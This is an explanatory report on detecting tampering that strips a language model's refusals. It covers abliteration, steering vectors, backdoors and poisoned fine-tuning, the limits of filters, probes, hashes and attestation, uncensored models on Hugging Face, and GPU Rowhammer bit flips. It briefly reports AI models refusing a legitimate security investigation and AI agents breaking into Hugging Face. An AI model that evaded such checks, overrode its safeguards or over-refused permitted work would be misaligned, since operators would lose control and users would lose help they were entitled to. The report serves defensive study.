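# Detecting jailbreaks that alter a model's weights or activations

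## Why an input filter cannot see a change to the model

A jailbreak gets a language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. In most jailbreaks, a user disguises a harmful request as something like a riddle or a piece of code, and the model answers where it would have refused the plain version. Other attacks leave the wording alone and alter the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training and stored in the model file, or its activations, which are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. Any such change that the model's developer or operator did not approve is called tampering.

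Input filters, a common defence against jailbreaks, use a classifier or rule to inspect the user's text before the model answers. Tampering with the model's weights or activations doesn't change that text, so detecting it takes other methods, such as examining the model file, the computer's memory, the activations or the model's behaviour. The problem has grown with the spread of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only 6 to 12 months.

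### One request followed through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, refuses the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia", although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Anthropic's researchers published a study of this refusal in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's site for research into how models compute. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so the sizes below are for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Most current language models share the same general design.

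Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 entries. The model replaces each token with a vector, a row of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vectors through 24 layers. Each layer reads a vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector serves as a running total. This running total is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of a layer as two additions. If *h* is the vector for one token as it enters the layer, then, leaving out some technical steps:

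*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h* and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention step brings in information from earlier in the text, so the vector for "ammonia" can reflect that "bleach" came before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each token's vector separately. The next layer starts from *h″*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each of the 201,088 possible next tokens. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so in the bleach case the early sign of a refusal is a high probability for "I".

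The weights are the numbers inside these steps. gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion of them, including 19.1 billion in the MLP steps, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are different for every text. If the bleach request is ten tokens long, the residual stream has 10 × 24 × 2,880 values, or about 690,000, counting once per layer.

A model uses this arithmetic for refusals and all other answers alike. Developers train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data and so changing its weights. The Anthropic researchers found recurring patterns of activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to particular dangers. These activate other patterns that respond to many kinds of harmful request, which then lead to a refusal. The researchers found very few refusal patterns when they built their analysis tools from general training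 text alone. They took this as a sign that a model learns about many kinds of harm during general training, and that fine-tuning later connects this knowledge to refusing. If they are right, a change to the weights could break that connection without removing the knowledge.

Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a simple form of this connection in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Each model had a refusal direction, a direction in the space of activations along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers. Erasing that direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Two kinds of tampering exploit this finding. Abliteration alters the weights so that the refusal direction no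 longer leads the model to refuse. The other kind adds a steering vector to the activations at run time to shift the model's behaviour, and it leaves the stored weights unchanged.

Later work complicates this picture. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including unsafe, unanswerable and incomplete ones. Typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet pushing the activations along any of the 11 raised the refusal rate in much the same way. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model whose middle layers separate harmful from harmless requests. The refusal itself forms in the late layers, along a direction almost at right angles to the one that separates the requests. The middle layers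 of such a model could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after someone had disabled its refusals, so a detector that monitored only those layers would miss the change.

### The argument

The model's output can be written as

*y* = *f*(*x*, *W*, *d*)

where *x* is the whole input text, *W* the weights and *d* any intervention in the activations at run time. In normal use there is no intervention, and *d* = 0. (Where software picks tokens partly at random, assume the same random draws throughout.) An input filter computes a separate function, *g*(*x*), whose value is "allow" or "block".

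Suppose three machines receive the bleach request. The first runs the original weights, *W*₀, the second runs altered weights, *W*₁, and the third runs the original weights with a steering vector, *d*. The first output, *f*(*x*, *W*₀, 0), is a refusal, while *f*(*x*, *W*₁, 0) and *f*(*x*, *W*₀, *d*) may both be advertisements. The filter's verdict is *g*(*x*) in all three cases, so for a given text it carries no information about *W* or *d*. A larger classifier with better training data would judge *x* better, but it still would not take *W* or *d* as input.

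A filter's records might provide indirect evidence of tampering. If word spread that a service had stopped refusing, people might send it more openly harmful requests, and the operator could notice the filter blocking more of them. But this would be evidence of a change in users' behaviour, which has many other possible causes, and an alteration that nobody had yet discovered would not produce such a rise.

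Arditi and colleagues also showed that erasing the refusal direction at run time is mathematically equivalent to a certain edit of the weights, so the two models give the same outputs for every input. Someone who sees only the outputs therefore cannot tell which change was made, and someone who checks only the stored weights will find the edit but miss the run-time intervention.

### What filters can still do

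An input filter may protect people even if it reveals nothing about the model. Suppose an insider removes a hosted model's refusals but leaves its input filter running. An openly harmful request still has to pass the filter, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists clearly harmful requests among the things such filters can block. A user would have to disguise the request, which usually makes the answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply.

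This argument applies only in part to output filters, which inspect the answer. Because *y* depends on *W* and *d*, they can catch some of the dangerous answers that an altered model gives. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. People hired to attack the older arrangement found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries; against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000. An alarm from either kind of filter does not identify the cause, since a harmful answer can come from altered weights or from intact weights and a clever prompt. To distinguish these cases, an operator could put the same request to a reference model, which is a trusted version of the suspect model, and compare the two. The filter's alarm would prompt this comparison, but the comparison itself would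 be the tampering detector.

Some deployed systems also read activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes separate guard models on the input and output as the usual arrangement in production, and as the best option without access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own model has that access. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, written for general readers, describes a new system that screens all traffic with a probe, a very simple classifier that works on Claude's activations. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In a month of use, the complete system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. This is its false positive rate, the share of unaltered or harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags.

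A probe reads activations, which depend on *x*, *W* and *d* together, so the argument against input filters does not apply to it. But its makers train it to recognise harmful conversations in one particular model, not to recognise that the model has changed. Altered weights could shift the activations so far that the probe flags ordinary conversations or misses harmful ones, and an operator who saw no alarms would have no reason to worry. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) raises this problem for routine updates such as fine-tuning and compression, and points out that earlier studies usually tested a monitor only on the model it was built for.

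All these defences also need an operator who keeps them running. Developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Can Open Be Too Open?* about output filters, which no outsider can enforce on local copies.

Input filters help least when the alteration changes how the model responds to harmless requests. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a company engineer who slips poisoned data into a model's training so that it more often writes code with security holes. A customer then asks for a login page and receives one with a flaw in it. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not for flaws in login pages. The problem is harder with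 a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into the weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be an ordinary phrase, so there is no reason for an input filter to block it unless someone already knows it is the trigger.

### Who holds the weights

Whether anyone could detect a change depends largely on who has the weights. There are three main settings.

If someone downloads an open-weight model, alters it and runs it on their own hardware, nobody else can detect the change. The first misuse risk of open release listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is that the developer can neither monitor the copies nor trace a particular misuse to its source. The developer cannot recall the copies either. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that once gpt-oss was public, it could not add further safeguards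 or revoke anyone's access. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger version at over 3 million a month.

The models' built-in refusals also offer little protection in this setting. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some of which researchers had specially hardened. Each model's safeguards failed under at least one attack that lowered its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. (The paper defines tampering more broadly than this report does above, and includes well-meant fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards.) A developer can influence private copies only before release, by improving the model's tamper resistance, which is how well its safeguards survive attempts to change its weights or activations.

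Detection becomes possible again when the person who altered the model uploads it for others, as people have done with thousands of models that no longer refuse requests. The hosting platform, researchers and anyone who downloads the copy can then examine it. These copies are worth examining because, as Tse and colleagues observe, uploading lets a single alteration reach many users.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service keeps its model's weights to itself but lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data. The result may be a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. The company is well placed to detect a harmful change because it can read the customer's data, runs the training, and holds both the original model and the altered one. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences which act during or after fine-tuning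 depend on this kind of central control, so they are of little use for models that people download.

Every customer's model differs from the original, because customers pay for the changes, so the company has to work out which changes are dangerous. It can't do this just by reading the training data. Hossain and colleagues cite attacks in which carefully constructed data passes a provider's checks and still produces a harmful model. Tse and colleagues report that honest customers can also weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on common, harmless datasets. People who use the customer's finished product see only its answers, so they can detect very little.

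Someone or something other than the operator may alter a deployed model. The operator in this case is honest and wants to know about the change. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. An attacker may swap the weights in a public registry or during a download, or an insider may edit them on the company's servers. A developer may also deploy the wrong model by mistake or trust a false label. A fault in a processor's memory can also change a weight after the machine has loaded it.

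The operator can examine everything, from the file to the activations. The simplest check uses a hash, a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Zingg and colleagues recommend comparing the hash of a downloaded model with that of the original, but concede that many users will not know to do this. Messenger notes that a hash check also rejects legitimate variants, such as a model that someone has converted to another format or compressed by storing its weights less precisely. A hash of the stored file also cannot detect a memory fault or a steering vector, because both come after loading.

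Customers of a hosted model have fewer ways to check it than its operator does. According to Zingg and colleagues, they can only test it from outside, by studying its answers, running benchmarks or looking for patterns of response that identify a particular model. Attestation, a statement signed by hardware that a machine has loaded particular software and data, could give them stronger evidence, but they would have to trust the hardware's maker instead of the company that runs the model. Attestation also doesn't show that the official weights are safe. If the developer, or an insider there, put in a backdoor during training, the official weights contain it and every hash will match. Publishing the training data and code would not rule this out, as Zingg and colleagues explain, because repeating the training does not reproduce exactly the same weights, and few organisations could afford to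 try.

### Four questions for any detector

Methods for detecting tampering differ so much that a single accuracy figure is a poor way to judge them. More useful questions are what a method inspects, what it assumes can be trusted, what it compares the model against, and what happens after an alarm.

A detection method can only find changes that show up in what it inspects. Checking the stored model file cannot reveal a steering vector, and testing the model with questions will miss a backdoor unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger.

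Every detection method relies on something it does not check, which is easy to overlook. Zingg and colleagues imagine an attacker who offers poisoned weights on a website that imitates the real one. If a user took the hash from that site too, it would match the poisoned weights. A scan depends on the machine that runs it, and a method that prompts the model to report its own state depends on the report being accurate. Filters are often language models, so someone with access to a company's servers might alter the filter as well as the main model.

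The best standard to compare a model against is an exact reference model, but the operator may not have one, or the one they have may contain the same fault. Some methods instead compare the model with typical values from other models, which requires a threshold for how unusual a model must be before it counts as suspect. Suppose a platform holds 1,000 unaltered models and 10 altered ones, and scans them with a method that catches every altered model and has a false positive rate of 1%. The scan will raise about 20 alarms, about half of them false.

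How useful an alarm is depends on what someone can do in response. An operator with a clean copy of the weights can reload it in minutes. A platform can take down an altered model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. If the official weights contain a backdoor, there may be no clean copy to restore, and the sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch. Zingg and colleagues report that easier repairs, such as further fine-tuning, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the backdoor better.

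## Open models published with their refusals removed

People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosts thousands of models altered this way. Their makers used abliteration or fine-tuning, or merged a model with one that was already altered. They usually want others to find and use their work, so they advertise the change in the model's name or description.

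### Finding them by their labels

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) was the first large survey of these models. Sokhansanj used a program to search Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak". Removing image generators and other models that don't write text left 8,608 repositories (pages of files, usually for one model) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. These were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. They had at least 43 million downloads in total, compared with 38 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from just five accounts made up 61% of the downloads.

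A search like this also returns irrelevant models. One of the search terms was "roleplay", and a model made for role-play may still have all its refusals. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results, and GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 held newly altered models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers, and the rest held merged models and training data. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgements, so its error rate is unknown.

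Journalists and bloggers have published smaller counts since then. In May, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 had "abliterated", "uncensored" or a similar tag. By September, Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, had found 8,159 by searching for "abliterated" alone. These counts can't be read as a trend because each search used different terms. 10a Labs provides better evidence of growth because it applied one method to the whole period. It found about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated much of the work, and an average of about 338 a month over the next four and a half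 months.

### How often they answer

A label doesn't prove that a model has lost its refusals, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the labelled models and five unaltered ones. A program picked the 20 by taking a leading candidate from each model family, favouring large and recent models, so they were not a random sample.

The test used 50 requests on topics such as fraud, disinformation and dangerous instructions. Sokhansanj drafted them with another model's help and edited them by hand. He avoided the standard safety tests because the makers of altered models may have trained on them. All but three were plain requests with no prompt jailbreak. GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300 responses. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also considered as a judge, agreed only 68.3% of the time, so the choice of judge could have changed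 the result considerably.

If partial answers count as compliance, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The difference was especially large for requests for harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing message, where compliance rose from almost nothing to over 75%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

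Messenger gives the rate for altered models as 74–80%, which seems to combine results from two versions of the same study rather than show the range across models. 10a Labs cites 74.1% from Sokhansanj's September 2025 preprint, and the article published a month later gives 80.0%. Individual models varied more than this, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

Sokhansanj also concludes that removing a model's refusals reduces its capabilities only slightly, but the evidence is indirect. About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the unaltered models, and the test didn't measure whether the remaining responses were accurate.

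### What Hugging Face prohibits and removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to the archived copy in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for either purpose. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value, both in what users see and in how content represents people. That principle is easier to apply to a faked image of a real person than to a text model that answers whatever its user asks.

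The company can remove content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas describes a clause that also lets the company moderate material outside the listed categories as machine learning advances. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The altered version's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker's article appeared on 11 November, the same creator still had several other altered models on the site, including another GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Other accounts still offered models marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Stokel-Walker writes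 that Nvidia's purchase of the platform has made the matter more pressing.

### Altered models under ordinary names

So far, people have found altered models mostly by reading what their makers wrote about them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to go beyond these descriptions. They started from a small set of known examples, mapped the connections between models, and trained a program to find others. According to 10a Labs, they identified 11,000 altered models. A model with a false name and an invented history could still escape this kind of search.

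Someone can also use an altered model without meaning to. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a model with its refusals removed. About one in six of these projects processes documents, and an office worker using one would have little reason to ask how its model handles dangerous requests.

Without a reference model, a high rate of compliance with harmful requests shows that a model is permissive but not that anyone has tampered with it. Messenger put 20 harmful requests to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which is labelled as an ordinary instruction-trained model, and it answered 95% of them. Messenger treats this as mislabelling, but a developer who gave a model little safety training could produce the same result as someone who later removed that training. Compliance also varies among unaltered models. One of Sokhansanj's, a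 version of Qwen-14B that DeepSeek had trained further, answered 39% of harmful requests, while the other four answered 18% or fewer.

### What each party can check

Hugging Face can see the names, descriptions, upload dates and files of everything it hosts publicly, often including both an altered model and its original. The company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a feature that lets users flag content for review. Hugging Face's partner Protect AI also scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's eSafety Commissioner. This scan protects the computers of people who download models, but it doesn't detect the removal of refusals, which changes the weights without adding malicious code.

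Comparing each model's weights with those of its original would also flag every model fine-tuned for harmless reasons, and 10a Labs could not identify the original for 6% of the repositories it studied. Testing behaviour is slow at this scale, and Sokhansanj lacked the computing resources to test all 8,608 labelled models, let alone 2 million.

A company installing a model has an easier job because it only needs to check one. It can use a hash to check a file from the developer's own account, but not a compressed copy made by someone else. The hash should come from a source other than the hosting platform, since intruders can break into the platform. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Stack reported that Hugging Face later described its published packages and container images as "verified clean".

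The company can also test the model with some harmful requests. Going by Sokhansanj's averages, an altered model would answer about 16 out of 20 and an unaltered one about 4, so even a short test should catch many models loaded by mistake. But a deliberate attacker could plan for the test, since Messenger notes that people can train a model to refuse the requests in well-known tests and still comply with new ones. This is one reason to build scanners that check the activations for altered safety training.

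The original developer has the best reference model, and can use it to examine any public copy. The developer may require people to log in before downloading the original, but Sokhansanj points out that third parties who upload their own copies don't have to do the same. Before release, the developer can harden the model and measure what it would do without its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for such tests, saying that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models were rigorously testing the models' safety.

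None of the three can inspect a private copy, even one the public can use. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that altered GLM-5.3, kept the weights private and sells access to the model.

10a Labs reports that one account that had published 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies remained elsewhere. Similarly, 404 Media reported that when Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned image models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organised to save them and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

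### The dispute over hosting

Hugging Face's own staff had reason to want models that refuse less after the July break-in, because investigating it meant analysing large numbers of real attack commands. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and any passwords in it on those machines. Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the attacking agent had worked under no such restrictions.

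This is a good argument for open-weight models, but a weaker one for removing their refusals, because GLM-5.2 did the job as Z.ai released it. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

Researchers and teachers have a more direct use for altered models. Messenger's tests of a tampering scanner relied on five altered models that other people had published. Without such examples, it would be hard to know whether a scanner works on anything but its maker's own experiments. Guézennec, a French web consultant, asks Claude and an altered model the same question in training courses to show the audience what safety training does. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

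Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed is different. These models are also becoming more capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were built for fraud or for writing malware. That figure again relies on a language model's judgement, and it doesn't measure how much harm the projects have done.

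Much of the disagreement is about how many people would misuse an altered model if they had to make it themselves. Some evidence suggests that convenience matters. New GitHub projects using these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, around when ready-made models became easier to install and before the release of the tool that automated the alteration. 10a Labs infers that ease of installation drives use more than the number of altered models does. It also found that three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so a platform could reduce the convenient supply by acting against very few accounts. However, the evidence that convenience matters rests on a coincidence in timing. The software for altering models has also since become much easier to use, which weakens the case that removing ready-made copies would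 keep altered models from people who want them.

Taking these models down could also make tampering harder to detect. If Hugging Face removed every model tagged as uncensored, people who wanted to keep theirs online would have a reason to drop the tag, and searches like Sokhansanj's would no longer find those models. Its current practice may already encourage this in a small way. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised cyberattacks, but left up another by the same creator whose name did not.

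## Memory faults in graphics processors and checks that weights are unchanged

The simplest check for tampering is to hash the model's file. This check ignores the model's description, so removing a tag does not affect it. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash under a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. If a user hashes a downloaded model and gets the hash that the developer published, the file is almost certainly identical to the developer's. A match does not show who published the hash, so developers also sign their models.

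### Signed model files

To sign a model, a developer hashes its files and combines the result with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project that provides free software for both steps. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* in April 2025. The software works with models of any size and format. HiddenLayer, an AI security company that helped develop the standard, says that large model collections such as Nvidia's NGC catalogue are adopting it.

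Developers can sign a model with their own pair of keys, with a certificate they made themselves, or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model enters the identity they expect. This helps when a website imitates the real one and publishes a matching hash for its poisoned weights. The attacker could also sign those weights, and the signature would be valid but carry the wrong identity. The check would then fail for a user who entered the real developer's identity, but not for one who accepted any valid signature.

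Google (2023) argued that signing makes this kind of substitution detectable, because an altered model will either fail the check or be traceable to the person who altered it. This is optimistic for self-signed certificates, which can carry any name. A successful check confirms that someone with the creators' key signed the files, which is a weaker guarantee than the one described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), that the model is exactly what its creators intended. An intruder who steals the key can produce a valid signature, and if an insider alters the weights before the company signs them, the altered weights will also pass the check.

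### Why compression changes the hash

Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits each, and users often compress them to 8 or 4. Suppose one weight is 0.0137. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the compression software stores the nearest one, perhaps 0.0125. It does the same for nearly every other weight, and a 140-gigabyte file shrinks to about 35 gigabytes.

Compressing a model may barely change its behavior, but it completely changes the model's hash. Removing the model's refusals also completely changes the hash, so comparing hashes can't show which change was harmless.

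Whoever compresses a model can sign the new version, but users then have to trust that person as well as the developer. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that each round of fine-tuning or compression requires a new hash and signature, and that a company may have to check dozens of versions a day. Rather than trust the new signature, a user who has the signed original could repeat the compression and compare the results, if the software gives exactly the same output every time. Otherwise, a detector can compare the two models' activation patterns, which need not match exactly.

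### What attestation adds

Customers of a hosted model don't have access to the weights file, so they cannot hash it. Confidential computing offers them indirect evidence that the weights are unchanged. The hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including system software controlled by the machine's owner, and provides a signed attestation of what it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.

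*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how this works for Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The customer's software first confirms that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product running in confidential mode. It then requests Nvidia's reference values for the chip's driver and firmware and compares them with the values in the chip's signed report. If they all match, the software treats the chip as being in the expected state.

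These measurements cover the software that controls the chip, not the model's weights. To include the weights, the operator has to run attested software that hashes them while loading them and adds the hash to its report. The customer could then confirm which weights the machine had loaded without receiving a copy. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs designed a similar system that computes the hash on the GPU itself. Existing hardware could run the hashing, but attesting the GPU depended on a forthcoming Intel technology.

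Confidential mode also slows the model down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that an H100, a common data-centre GPU, produced 17.7% fewer tokens per second with one model and 21.1% fewer with another.

A measurement taken at launch can't detect later changes. Any protection after launch depends on how the chip secures its memory, and published accounts of Nvidia's chips conflict. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's main memory is unprotected in confidential mode and that its successor, the B100, adds encryption. The Blackwell benchmark also describes weights in GPU memory as protected on that newer generation. But according to *CloakLM* (2026), both generations leave the weights unencrypted and only control which programs can read them. If so, confidential mode might do little against memory faults, because access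 controls block unauthorized requests, and a fault can change a bit without any request to write to it.

### One changed bit

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program causes errors in memory that it has no permission to change. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such errors in GPU memory. They tested four sections of memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, and found eight errors, each affecting a single bit.

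They then used these errors against five image-recognition models. Changing one bit was enough to reduce each model's accuracy to less than 1%, in the worst case from 80% to 0.1%. The model files on disk were unchanged, so their hashes would still have matched.

One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent, which sets its scale, and ten for its digits. Changing the last of the digit bits barely alters the value, but changing the highest exponent bit can multiply it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. The resulting error then spreads through every later layer.

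The attacker's program has to run on the same GPU as the victim's model. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* therefore identifies the main concern as cloud services, where several customers may share a GPU, rather than people with a GPU at home.

The researchers informed Nvidia in January 2025. In July the company published a notice advising customers to turn on error correction, which repairs small errors in memory. Nvidia wrote that doing so "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). This was reasonable advice at the time, because all the errors Lin and colleagues had found were in single bits. But error correction can slow the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory. *GPUBreach* (2026), in which the Toronto group showed that an attacker could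 use such errors to take control of the host computer, notes that some users leave error correction off for these reasons.

### How error correction handles one, two and three wrong bits

Error correction stores extra check bits with each block of data. A simple version stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. These are the only two valid patterns, and they differ in all four places.

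If one bit of 0000 flips, the memory might hold 0001. This is one change away from 0000 and three away from 1111, so the hardware restores 0000. If two bits flip, the memory might hold 0011, which is two changes away from both, so the hardware can detect the error but cannot correct it. If three bits flip, the memory might hold 0111, which is one change away from 1111. The hardware then changes the remaining 0 to 1 and records a successful repair, although all four bits are now wrong.

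Real memory uses a code with fewer check bits but the same weakness. Nvidia doesn't publish its design, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from experiments that the A6000 keeps one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The card repairs a single wrong bit in a block. When it detects two, it stops every program it is running and then needs a reset. The researchers also found a case of three wrong bits in which the card changed a fourth, counted this as a correction and kept running, which engineers call silent data corruption. With more than three wrong bits, the hardware may report an error or make another false repair, depending on which bits are wrong.

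Even after the A6000 detected two wrong bits, programs already running on it could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds.

### GPUThor

After GPUBreach, the Toronto group developed GPUThor, an attack that caused more than 114,000 errors per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. With so many errors, two or three sometimes fell within the same 16 bytes. The researchers tested four sections of memory on each of four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Error correction was off in these tests.

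| Card | Changed bits per gigabyte | Blocks with two wrong bits | Blocks with three wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

All four cards therefore had errors that correction could not have repaired. The researchers could turn on correction only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three did not offer the option. In about four days of testing with correction on, the A6000 had 94 errors that it detected but could not repair, roughly one an hour, and one silent error. Each detected error stopped everything running on the card.

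With error correction off, the researchers took control of the host computer through each of the four cards in about a minute. They also took control with correction on, but only through the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the takeover worked on all four cards with correction on, a broader claim than the paper makes.

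Reducing a model's accuracy or taking control of the host is different from jailbreaking the model, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor was designed to remove a model's refusals. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) summarises separate research showing that changing a small number of bits in a language model's weights can also remove its refusals.

### Unaffected hardware and Nvidia's response

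GPUThor caused no errors on several other Nvidia products, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, the newer Ada workstation cards, and the A30, a data-centre GPU which uses a different type of memory, HBM2. The earlier GPUHammer tests caused none on the A100, which also uses HBM. These results are reassuring for large AI services, which mostly use data-centre GPUs, but they don't prove that the hardware is immune, and the researchers suggest that a different attack pattern might succeed on some of these products.

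Neither the GPUHammer study nor the GPUThor study reported any wrong bits on an A100. The Next Web relayed a report that GPUThor's takeover could still work on the A100, but Lin and colleagues argue only that its error correction has the same weakness, so three wrong bits in one block could get past it.

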